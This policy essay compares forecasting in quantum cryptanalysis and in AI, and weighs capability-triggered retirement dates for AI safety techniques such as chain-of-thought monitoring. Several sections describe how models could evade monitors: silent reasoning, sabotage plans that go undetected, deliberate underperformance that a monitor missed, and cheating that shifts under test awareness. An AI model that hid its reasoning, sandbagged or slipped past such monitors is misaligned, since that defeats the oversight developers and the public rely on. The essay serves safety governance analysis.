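Anthropic says it does not specify its tests years ahead because AI is developing too fast. This is one version of a common claim that quantum computing is easier to forecast than AI. People who make this claim argue that NIST can choose a date for retiring RSA because engineers build quantum computers step by step and mostly in public. They argue that new AI abilities appear with little warning, so nobody can schedule the retirement of a safety technique that depends on a model lacking one of them.

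The record only partly supports the claim that quantum computing is easier to forecast than AI. Researchers know what a quantum computer must do to break RSA, while nobody knows what measured level of ability would defeat most AI safety techniques. But forecasts of when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer will arrive have moved about as sharply, relative to the time remaining, as forecasts of advanced AI.

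### How many qubits an attack needs

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are very prone to errors. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one *logical* qubit that fails far less often. The size of the machine an attacker needs depends on how many logical qubits the algorithm uses, how long it uses them, and how many physical qubits make up each one.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate to under a million, though the attack would take up to a week. Both papers assumed the same hardware, a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours and about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong.

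The whole saving therefore came from theory. Gidney used a form of approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, a denser way to store the idle ones, and a cheaper way to prepare the special states that some operations consume. His total has three parts:

- 1,280 idle logical qubits at 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400
- 131 active logical qubits at 1,352 each, or 177,112
- a work area of 170,352

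Gidney's estimate comes to 897,864 qubits, which he rounded up to a million to leave some slack. He saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions.

Nine months later, other researchers changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) put the requirement at about 100,000 qubits. The usual error-correcting code, the surface code, uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits for each logical qubit, where d sets the level of protection. Gidney used d = 25, which takes 1,249 physical qubits per logical qubit. The newer design uses codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, but these codes need connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build.

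Estimates for elliptic curves also fell. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, calculated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break Bitcoin's 256-bit curve in about 20 minutes. The best earlier estimate, for a different kind of hardware, was about 9 million. The team, most of it at Google, kept the circuits secret and published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which let others check the result without seeing the method. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that in June an independent group openly published a construction that needs similar resources.

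Two companies also published much lower estimates for other kinds of hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), by researchers at Oratomic, estimates that 26,000 qubits made from single atoms could break the P-256 curve in a few days. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works out a design for the French company Alice & Bob, whose *cat qubits* are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

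| Published | Method attacked | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid | Gidney and Ekerå |
| May 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same | Gidney |
| February 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | About 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, with distant connections | *The Pinnacle Architecture* |
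| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Superconducting grid | Babbush and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | A few days | Single atoms | *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* |
| October 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits | Pappalardo and colleagues |

A design with fewer qubits often needs better ones, so the last row does not mean that the machine is almost 900 times closer than in 2019. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that the suppressed error strikes a qubit about once a century, a far lower rate than anyone has measured. If it struck once an hour, their design would need about 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues think that half a million simple qubits would probably be easier to build than 100,000 of the Pinnacle kind.

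### Hardware progress and algorithmic progress

A code-breaking quantum computer will arrive when engineers can build as many good qubits as an attack needs. The number needed is falling as the number they can build rises. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the best machines of 2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits.

If engineers started with 1,100 qubits and doubled the number every year, they would reach 26,000 in about four and a half years and 500,000 in almost nine. A paper showing that 26,000 qubits are enough, rather than 500,000, could therefore bring the date forward by more than four years without any faster progress in hardware. The doubling rate is invented and qubits of different kinds are not interchangeable, but any steady growth in hardware gives a similar result.

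Hardware is usually the easier half to follow, because companies have to raise money, build machines and show them to customers, but it can still surprise people. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a record low failure rate of 0.0005%, which suggests that reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than people thought.

Theoretical progress comes in steps, but the steps follow a rough trend. Pappalardo and colleagues multiply the number of qubits by the running time to get a single measure of the resources needed to break RSA. Over about fifteen years, better algorithms, error correction and hardware designs reduced this figure from 10 billion qubit-days to 70,000. On average, it halved every ten or eleven months. Someone who extended that trend would have expected large reductions in 2026, but would not have known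 which design would produce them.

Cloudflare explained in April that progress in quantum computing is hard to anticipate because hardware, error correction and algorithms advance separately, and gains in one multiply gains in the others. In 2025, machines built from single atoms proved easier to scale up than expected. Oratomic then found that such machines might need only three or four physical qubits for each logical one, compared with roughly a thousand for noisy superconducting machines. A forecaster who tracked only the number of qubits in existing computers would have missed Oratomic's finding.

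### What experts expected, and the 2029 targets

Since 2019 Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have asked experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key within a day. The experts choose probability ranges, so each average has a low and a high value. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) put the chance at 19% to 34% within ten years. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* put it at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. By these estimates, the machine becomes more likely than not to exist somewhere around 2035 to 2040.

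Some of the one-year jump of up to 15 percentage points may be noise. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* that only 26 experts answered, down from 37 in 2023, and that the middle range they could choose ran from 30% to 70%. Two or three people choosing a different range could move the average noticeably. None of the 26 was based in China. The estimates have also fallen before, with the 2022 and 2023 surveys less optimistic about the mid-2030s than those of 2019 to 2021.

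Ivezic's more serious complaint is that the survey was already out of date when it appeared in March 2026. The experts had cited Gidney's 2025 paper, but the Pinnacle, Google and Oratomic results came too late for them to consider.

Expectations had moved again by April. *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson warned that hardware experts now expected a code-breaking machine by around 2029. Cloudflare contrasted the new results with typical earlier dates of 2035 or later, and inferred from Google's priorities that Google was worried about 2030.

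Bernstein had less to revise than other forecasters. Bernstein (2026) pointed to his slides from 2023, which gave a 50% chance that a secret machine would break 2,048-bit RSA by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. He also noted then that people commonly make the mistake of ignoring advances in algorithms. His forecast is weak evidence that the change was foreseeable, because among many forecasters somebody will usually look right afterwards, and no machine is yet known to have broken 2,048-bit RSA.

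Companies changed their plans within months of the new estimates:

- Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* set 2029 for the company's migration and gave three reasons: progress in hardware, in error correction and in estimates of what factoring requires.
- Cloudflare chose 2029 in April, and later moved to 2027.
- Microsoft (2026) chose 2029 in June. *Microsoft PQC Acceleration* (2026) notes that this was four years earlier than the date Microsoft had published only ten months before.

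These dates are for finishing a migration, and a careful company would want to finish before it expects a large enough quantum computer. Even so, they show how little reason there is to trust published quantum dates. NIST's draft deadline of 2035 looked cautious to many people in 2024, but by mid-2026 three of the companies that run much of the internet were planning to finish six years earlier. Gidney had supported NIST's dates in 2025, even though he didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, because he preferred "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

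### How regular the AI trends are

The best-known measure of general progress in AI is METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, or every 130.8 days counting only models from 2023 onwards. METR's previous set of tasks had given 165.3 days for the recent period, so better measurement alone changed the estimate by about a month.

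The time horizon grows 3.6-fold a year at the slower of those two rates and 6.9-fold at the faster. After two years, the faster rate gives a time horizon nearly four times as long.

The predicted dates differ much less. A tenfold increase takes about 21 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one, so a forecaster who picked the wrong rate would be off by seven months. When progress is fast, even a large error about how capable models will be leads to only a modest error about when they will reach a given level.

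*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that its author expected the leading model to have a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of less than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had reached about 12 hours. If the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would have passed 24 hours in June, six months earlier than predicted. The author warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.

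This trend may also change pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year* put recent growth at tenfold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The trend has been fairly regular, but it is becoming harder to observe. METR has been running out of tasks that the best models fail, and it says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all.

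Forecasts of particular milestones have moved further. The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes forecasts, defines an *automated coder* as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. In its next update, the group moved its forecasts only slightly earlier.

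The group made another large change on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

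The AI milestone was closer than the quantum date to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the three-year AI revision and the quantum revision of five years or more as shares of the time remaining. The quantum date moved from 2035 to about 2030 when 2035 was nine years away, so forecasters cut the remaining time by a little over half. Kokotajlo cut the time remaining in his forecast by almost 40% in three months, and Sentinel cut its remaining time by about two-thirds. By this measure, neither field has been clearly easier to forecast.

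### Predicting a trend and predicting an ability

A forecaster can be right about the general pace of AI and still be badly wrong about one ability. Mathematics is an extreme case. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about 24 years earlier than forecast.

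Nobody had forecast a date for some AI results, because most experts did not think they were possible. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI in October, that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. The mathematician David Harvey noted that people had widely believed n log n to be the best possible.

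Whether an AI safety technique works usually depends on one specific ability, which for chain-of-thought monitoring is the ability to reason silently. METR's time horizon trend measures how long a task a model can finish, and most models write a great deal while they work, so a steady rise in the trend is little evidence of what they can do silently. The eightfold rise in silent mathematics between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came with a single new model, while a time horizon takes about 13 months to grow that much at METR's faster rate.

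Quantum computing is easier to forecast in one respect, even if its progress is uneven. Shor's algorithm defines the task exactly, so engineers can calculate how much a new machine or a new code changes the estimate. AI researchers can't make a similar calculation because, although they can measure a model's silent mathematical reasoning to a tenth of a minute, they don't know whether a model needs ten minutes or ten hours of silent reasoning to plan sabotage that a monitor would miss.

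### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers have argued for years about whether AI abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. The paper defined an *emergent* ability as one that was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

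Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. For example, a grader might give no credit for a partly correct answer when a model has to get ten steps right in a row.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
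| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column improves steadily, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would see almost no progress at first and then a rapid rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the apparent jumps turned into smooth curves.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that some abilities stayed at chance level until a model's general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even with smoother scoring. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) forecast several supposedly emergent abilities from the results of weaker models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) found that performance on particular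 tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases it examined.

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) tried a more practical approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used this to predict when it would appear without the extra training. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. A developer that quadruples its computing power in a year would get about a year's warning, or less if its algorithms also improve.

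A sudden jump in models' ability to complete whole tasks can still be dangerous, even if partial credit shows gradual progress. A plan to sabotage a company's systems may need every step to work, so the right-hand column of the table is the one that matters to the defenders, but they can use the left-hand column as a warning. Testers who know that models get 80% of the steps right, and that this figure is rising, have good reason to expect trouble even if no model has yet completed a whole plan. This works only if testers know the steps in advance and models try their best, and neither is certain.

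The newest evidence from real models is also mixed. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench looks like a jump, but OpenAI suspects it is inflated. The sudden effect of test awareness on Claude Fable 5.2's cheating is still a tentative finding, but it would be harder to forecast because it changes what a model does with an ability it already had. None of the work on scoring methods explains how to predict such a change.

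### Forecast error compared with lead time

A date's usefulness depends on how large the forecast error is compared with the lead time for a replacement. If the lead time is L years, a planner who wants to be ready even if the breaking capability arrives E years early has to start L + E years before the expected date.

If L is 10 and E is 5, the planner starts 15 years ahead. That is expensive but possible, and the forecast date still determines when to start. If L is 2 and E is 24, the planner would have to start 26 years ahead. The forecast is then almost useless for scheduling, and the planner would do better to start at once or rely on another signal.

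The ratio E/L measures this. The table uses the size of the recent change in each forecast as a rough substitute for its error, except in the last row, where the event has happened and the table uses the actual error. The lead time for a government's cryptography is the 10 to 20 years given by Moody and colleagues.

Nobody has measured the lead time for replacing an AI safety technique, so the table assumes two years. This is a reasonable guess, since Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile in July 2025 and no replacement was ready about seventeen months later.

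| Forecast | Change or error (E) | Lead time (L) | E/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking quantum computer, for a whole government | 5 years | 10 to 20 years | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| The same machine, for a company that can migrate in 3 years | 5 years | 3 years | 1.7 |
| METR time horizon of 24 hours | 6 months | 2 years | 0.25 |
| Kokotajlo's automated coder | 18 months | 2 years | 0.75 |
| Sentinel's superhuman AI | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
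| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 24 years | 2 years | 12 |

The first row has a low ratio mainly because governments migrate slowly. The forecast itself was poor. A company that could migrate in three years would have a ratio above one for the same machine, and would do better to watch the research and revise its plans. Cloudflare has done roughly that with its own target.

A government can still start too late when the ratio is low. If the expected date is 2035, the lead time is 10 years and the forecast could be off by 5, the government should have started in 2020, four years before NIST published the replacements. This calculation is Mosca's inequality with an allowance for forecast error.

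For AI, the ratio depends much more on what people try to forecast. A forecast of when a broad trend will reach its next level seems about as useful as NIST's dates are to a government, but a forecast of when one specific ability will arrive can be worthless. If replacing a safety technique took five years, Sentinel's ratio would fall to 0.6, but developers would be worse off because they would have had to start several years ago.

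### How much of the claim survives

There is a good case that AI is easier to forecast than quantum computing. The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell 20-fold with no change in hardware assumptions, and within months forecasters moved the expected arrival of a machine that could do it half a decade earlier. METR's trend in AI has been regular enough that choosing the wrong one of its two growth rates would shift the date of a tenfold improvement by only seven months.

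That case works against the claim as people usually state it, but it compares a specific event in one field with a general trend in the other. The resources needed for quantum factoring and AI's time horizon both follow fairly regular long-run trends. The arrival of a code-breaking quantum computer is a specific event, and the corresponding event in AI is the arrival of an ability that defeats a particular safety technique. The two fields are about equally easy to forecast on broad trends, but quantum forecasters are ahead on specific events because they know what the machine has to do and can estimate how far away it is. In mid-2026 *Quantum Horizon* put that distance at about 400-fold or more in physical qubits for elliptic curves. No AI developer can give a similar figure for the distance between its current model and one that could evade its monitor.

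This advantage is getting smaller. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks, and in the 2025 survey, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the date by two years or more. Quantum computers may therefore be closer to breaking current cryptography than published research indicates. A forecast of quantum hardware also covers only one way of breaking a method, as the weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December showed.

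Forecasts of when a quantum computer will break RSA now depend partly on how quickly AI improves. Babbush and colleagues note that researchers already use AI to speed up the search for better error-correcting codes, which help determine how large the computer has to be.

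## Differences that do not depend on forecasting

AI is not clearly harder to forecast than quantum computing, except when the forecast concerns one specific ability. The case for copying NIST's schedule therefore depends heavily on other similarities. The argument from precedent runs as follows. A public body can sensibly announce years ahead that it will retire a method if:

1. People can state precisely what the method assumes.
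2. Forecasters can say roughly when the breaking capability will arrive.
3. A replacement exists before the retirement date.
4. Someone can make the method's users keep to the date.
5. The breaking capability comes from outside, so the users do not control when it arrives.
6. People can tell when the method has failed.
7. Retiring the method late does some harm that nobody can undo, which makes it worth acting early.

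RSA at least roughly meets all seven conditions. If an AI safety technique also met them, a public body could announce its retirement in the same way.

### Stating the assumption

NIST names the mathematical problem in the titles of its older guidelines on key establishment. Moody and colleagues list one guideline for schemes "using discrete logarithm-based cryptography" and another for schemes "using integer factorization cryptography". Adding a key size completes the assumption, which for integer factorization is that nobody can factor a number of that length.

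No AI safety technique rests on such a short assumption. A developer who relies on chain-of-thought monitoring assumes that the model cannot plan serious harm without revealing it in writing. Before anyone can test that, they have to decide what counts as serious harm and what counts as revealing it. A testable version might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of this model's attempts at any of 50 listed acts of sabotage succeed undetected by this monitor.

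Suppose testers run 3,000 attempts and none succeeds unnoticed. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident the rate is lower. But a rate just below one in 1,000 would still produce almost 1,000 unnoticed successes in a million attempts. By comparison, an attacker who makes a trillion guesses at a 128-bit key has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of finding it.

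Confidence in RSA also comes from observation, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. But decades of failed attempts to factor large numbers efficiently add up as evidence, because factoring is the same problem in 2026 as it was in 1977. AI developers replace their models every few months. Three thousand attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been poor evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more reasoning without writing it down.

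Cryptographers also measure strength in a common unit, bits, so NIST can write one rule for both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody can convert minutes of mathematics done without written reasoning into a gap in Elo points, so each AI safety technique would need its own rule. A rule for 2029 would also have to cover models that nobody has built yet.

### Whether a replacement exists

NIST finished its first replacements for RSA more than two years before it set the final retirement dates. In the 2024 draft, Moody and colleagues were already planning another signature standard, derived from a scheme called FALCON.

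After a cryptographic standard is published, systems still have to adopt it. Moody and colleagues describe several layers that depend on one another: network protocols, software libraries, hardware modules, and the systems that issue certificates. An application often cannot migrate until the layers beneath it have. But users can share the results of this work, since any website can use ML-KEM once the common libraries include it. A monitor that reads a neural network's internal activity is much less portable, because developers usually have to rebuild and retest it for each new model.

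The candidates to succeed today's AI safety techniques also have assumptions of their own.

| Technique | A leading candidate to succeed it | What the candidate would assume |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Monitors of the network's internal activity | Harmful plans leave a recognisable trace there, and the model has not learned to hide it |
| Behavioural testing | Simulations copied from real work | The model cannot tell the copy from the original |
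| Inability arguments | Arguments based on safeguards | The safeguards stop both people who misuse the model and the model itself |
| Human feedback and weaker judges | Debate between models | A true answer is easier to defend than a false one |

Better simulations are like a longer RSA key. They would postpone the failure of behavioural testing, but a model that keeps getting better at recognising tests will eventually recognise good simulations too. Monitors of internal activity are more like a new algorithm, because they do not require the model to write anything. But they are the least mature method in the table, so a developer could not safely plan around them yet.

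Announcing that a method will be retired can start work on a successor, even without a set date. In August 2015 the NSA said it would move to quantum-resistant methods, over a year before NIST formally asked cryptographers for candidates. The NSA gave no date, and the older methods stayed in use. By contrast, if a regulator set a firm date for ending chain-of-thought monitoring and nothing better was ready, developers might switch off a monitor that still caught some harmful plans.

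A regulator could avoid this by announcing, for example, that from 2029 no safety case may depend on chain-of-thought monitoring, while still requiring developers to run it. Similarly, an elliptic curve can probably stay in a hybrid scheme after 2035 without counting towards compliance. A developer with no other adequate argument could not then deploy its model. That might be the right result, but the deadline would in effect be a conditional ban on new models, and the regulator would have to defend it as one.

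Replacements can also be worse in some ways than what they replace. Post-quantum signatures are much larger than RSA signatures, and Regenscheid warns that this could cause difficulties for satellite navigation and for messages between vehicles. NIST could accept that drawback because its rules apply to every federal supplier. An AI developer that accepted a slower model in return for readable reasoning might lose customers to a competitor that did not.

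Developers can do some of the preparation for retiring a technique before they have a replacement. The AI equivalent of cryptographic agility would be a safety case in which one technique could fail without undermining the evidence from the others. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each company could use the roadmap to name the techniques it expects to stop working as its models improve, and what it is building to replace them.

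### Who could enforce a date

NIST's dates get much of their force from the President's executive order and the budget office's instructions to agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although part of NIST, has no comparable backing. It tests models by agreement with their developers, and nobody needs its approval to use a particular AI safety technique. The six companies have promised the White House, voluntarily according to Stan, that they will each hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

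Other authorities already have legal force. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. In the EU, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

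Congress is considering three bills that would go further than current federal arrangements. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Authority | Main power | Obstacle to enforcing a retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI at present | Tests models and writes guidance | Developers take part voluntarily |
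| White House accord | Dated promises from six companies | Voluntary, with no date for audits to finish |
| State laws | Require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports | Developers choose their own techniques |
| EU AI Office | Can seek a model's withdrawal, backed by fines | No list of approved or disallowed techniques |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and binding safety standards | A draft, with most measures delayed by 18 months |
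| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | A bill, with testing left to independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, and power to block dangerous models | A bill, with no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing what a retirement date would need. Its regulator could set binding standards, including one on which techniques a safety case may depend on. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait for most other measures the bill's biggest problem. That wait is twice the nine months between the study that found most leading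 models fairly monitorable and OpenAI's report of a substantial decrease in monitorability.

Even with the same legal powers as cryptographic regulators, an AI regulator would find it harder to check whether a developer had stopped relying on a retired technique. A laboratory can inspect a cryptographic module to see which algorithms it runs, but a safety case can depend on a retired technique without mentioning it. For example, a developer might remove chain-of-thought monitoring from its safety case and rely instead on low scores in tests of dangerous capabilities. If testers had read the model's reasoning to rule out deliberate underperformance, the safety case would still depend on the retired technique. An auditor would have to trace the source of each piece of evidence, which takes time and access that the White House accord does not guarantee.

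The lack of enforcement does not rule out setting a retirement date. Legislators could provide most of the missing authority, but auditors would also need a reliable way to find hidden dependencies.

### Control over the breaking capability

Mosca's inequality includes the time a migration takes and the time until a quantum computer can break the encryption. A bank that uses RSA can shorten its migration, but it cannot decide when someone else will build the computer. An AI developer has some control over how long its monitor remains effective, because it also builds the model that defeats the monitor.

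Suppose a developer needs two years to replace its monitor but plans to finish a model in nine months that will be able to evade the current one. A bank in that position would be exposed for fifteen months. The developer can instead delay the model for fifteen months, or try to train it to keep reasoning in readable text. A regulator could require similar measures. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

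A developer can decide whether to release a model but cannot fully choose its abilities in advance. For example, Astra became better at controlling its written reasoning during training, and OpenAI does not know why. Delaying a public release also does little to prevent harm from a model that staff already use inside the company, where it might sabotage research or security.

The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. Suppose delaying a model would cost its developer $1 billion and cost nobody else anything. If the model caused a disaster, the damage would total $100 billion, but the developer would pay only $5 billion of it. If delay would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile overall when the chance of disaster is above 1%, but worthwhile financially for the developer only when the chance is above 20%. A developer that judged the risk to be 10% could therefore profit by releasing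 the model, and would have a reason to interpret unclear test results favourably.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the developer had to pay $50 billion of the damage, its threshold would fall from 20% to 2%. Liability can't close the whole gap, because a disaster might cost more than the company is worth. Independent evaluators address a different part of the problem by taking the judgment away from the company that profits. The auditors in the White House accord are external, but each company hires its own, so they may have some reason to please it.

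Google both builds quantum computers and runs a browser that depends on the methods those computers would break. This does not create the same conflict of interest, because Google does not need to show that RSA is still secure before it can sell a quantum computer. Academics and rival companies can also check most published claims about RSA without Google's permission, while outsiders usually need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased AI model.

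Once someone has a large enough quantum computer, RSA is vulnerable for everyone that person can target. By contrast, a monitor fails on a model that reasons silently, but another company's monitor may still work on a different model. A single retirement date for the whole industry would therefore suit some developers badly, even if forecasters could predict each company's progress perfectly.

### Whether anyone would notice a failure

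Someone who can factor a challenge number can prove it by publishing the two primes, which anyone can multiply to check. The researchers who broke SHA-1 published two different files with the same hash, so anyone could confirm the break without trusting their account of how they did it.

When a monitor flags nothing, the model may be harmless or the monitor may have failed. Suppose a developer starts with an 80% chance that the model is harmless, a 10% chance that it misbehaves and the monitor works, and a 10% chance that it misbehaves and the monitor has failed. After a year without flags, the developer can rule out misbehaviour with a working monitor. The chance of undetected misbehaviour has then risen from 10% to about 11% (10 out of the remaining 90).

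Cryptographic failures can be silent too. During the Second World War, the Allies read German messages for years while German forces kept trusting the Enigma machine. An intelligence agency with a secret quantum computer would have good reason to hide it, and its victims would see nothing unusual in their traffic. The weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 are a milder example, since the public knows they exist but not which methods they affect.

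The better comparison is therefore between deliberate attempts to break each method. AI testers can plant cases. OpenAI, for example, told Astra to underperform without being caught, and OpenAI's monitor missed most of the questions Astra failed on purpose. That demonstrated a weakness about as clearly as factoring a challenge number does. But passing such a test is much weaker evidence for an AI technique than surviving attack is for a cryptographic method. Mathematicians who attack RSA want to succeed, because success would make them famous. In an AI test, the model itself has to demonstrate the weakness, and a model that wanted to keep its ability secret could fail the attempt on purpose. It might also hide its own plans better or worse than plans that testers told it to hide.

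Incident reports have a similar limit, because people can report only what they have noticed. But poor detection is a reason to set a retirement date, since the date takes effect even if nobody notices a failure. NIST would have less need for a date if every break of RSA were detected immediately.

### What cannot be undone

"Harvest now, decrypt later" attacks make early migration worthwhile for encrypted data, because nobody can take back what an eavesdropper has copied. The closest counterpart in AI is the release of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot withdraw the model or force anyone to install a safeguard.

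A safety argument for published weights has to hold for as long as anyone might use them. Suppose a developer publishes weights in 2027 because tests show that the model cannot help with a dangerous task. By 2030, someone might make the model capable of that task with better tools or further training. If the weights are still useful until 2032, people can misuse them for two years. If the developer had instead kept the model on its own servers and retested it with the newest tools every six months, it could have withdrawn the model within about six months of the argument failing, provided the tests worked. The developer loses this advantage if the weights are stolen, because the thief can keep a copy, just as an eavesdropper can keep encrypted traffic.

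Unlike a medical diagnosis, old model weights lose value over time. By 2030 a newer model may be so much better that few people would bother to modify one from 2027. That would reduce the extra harm from the old weights, but only if the newer model is as easy to obtain and misuse. If developers or governments have tightened access to newer models by then, an old unprotected copy could become more attractive.

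Work that a model has already done is easier to correct. If a monitor missed sabotage in 2026, harmful code might still be running years later, like a program that people still trust because of its old signature. Engineers can search for that code and replace it, though they may not find all of it. They can also store records of the model's reasoning and actions and check them again when they have a better monitor.

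A retirement date would help most with models that developers still control. Once a model's weights are published, a regulator that retires its safety argument cannot retrieve the copies, so the date that matters is the day of release.

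## Retirement triggered by a measured capability, with a latest date

While a developer still controls its model, the rule for retiring an AI safety technique could be a *capability trigger* instead of a calendar date. The technique's status would change when tests show that models have reached a stated level of ability, or on a *latest date* if nobody has recorded the trigger by then.

No developer or standards body appears to have proposed combining a capability trigger with a latest retirement date. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have published competing ideas about what to measure, and NIST has published advice on replacing cryptographic methods without disruption. The translation of NIST's statuses into AI terms, the trigger formula, the latest-date rule and all figures marked as assumed are illustrations.

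### Running a technique and relying on it

A developer runs a monitor if it switches the monitor on and responds to what is flagged, but it relies on the monitor only if its safety case would fail without it. A website that offers only RSA key exchange also relies on it, because nothing else protects the traffic. An AI developer can stop relying on a monitor and still leave it running, which makes sense as long as the monitor catches some harmful plans.

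NIST's statuses carry over fairly well if they apply to relying on a technique and not to running it.

| Status | Cryptographic method | AI safety technique |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | NIST approves it for the purpose | It can carry a safety argument alone |
| Deprecated | Users may continue if the data owner accepts the risk | It keeps running and counts as evidence, but cannot carry the argument alone |
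| Disallowed | Users may no longer use it for the purpose | It may keep running, but the argument has to succeed without it |
| Legacy use | Users may process data that already has its protection | It counts only as evidence about older models for which the assumption held |

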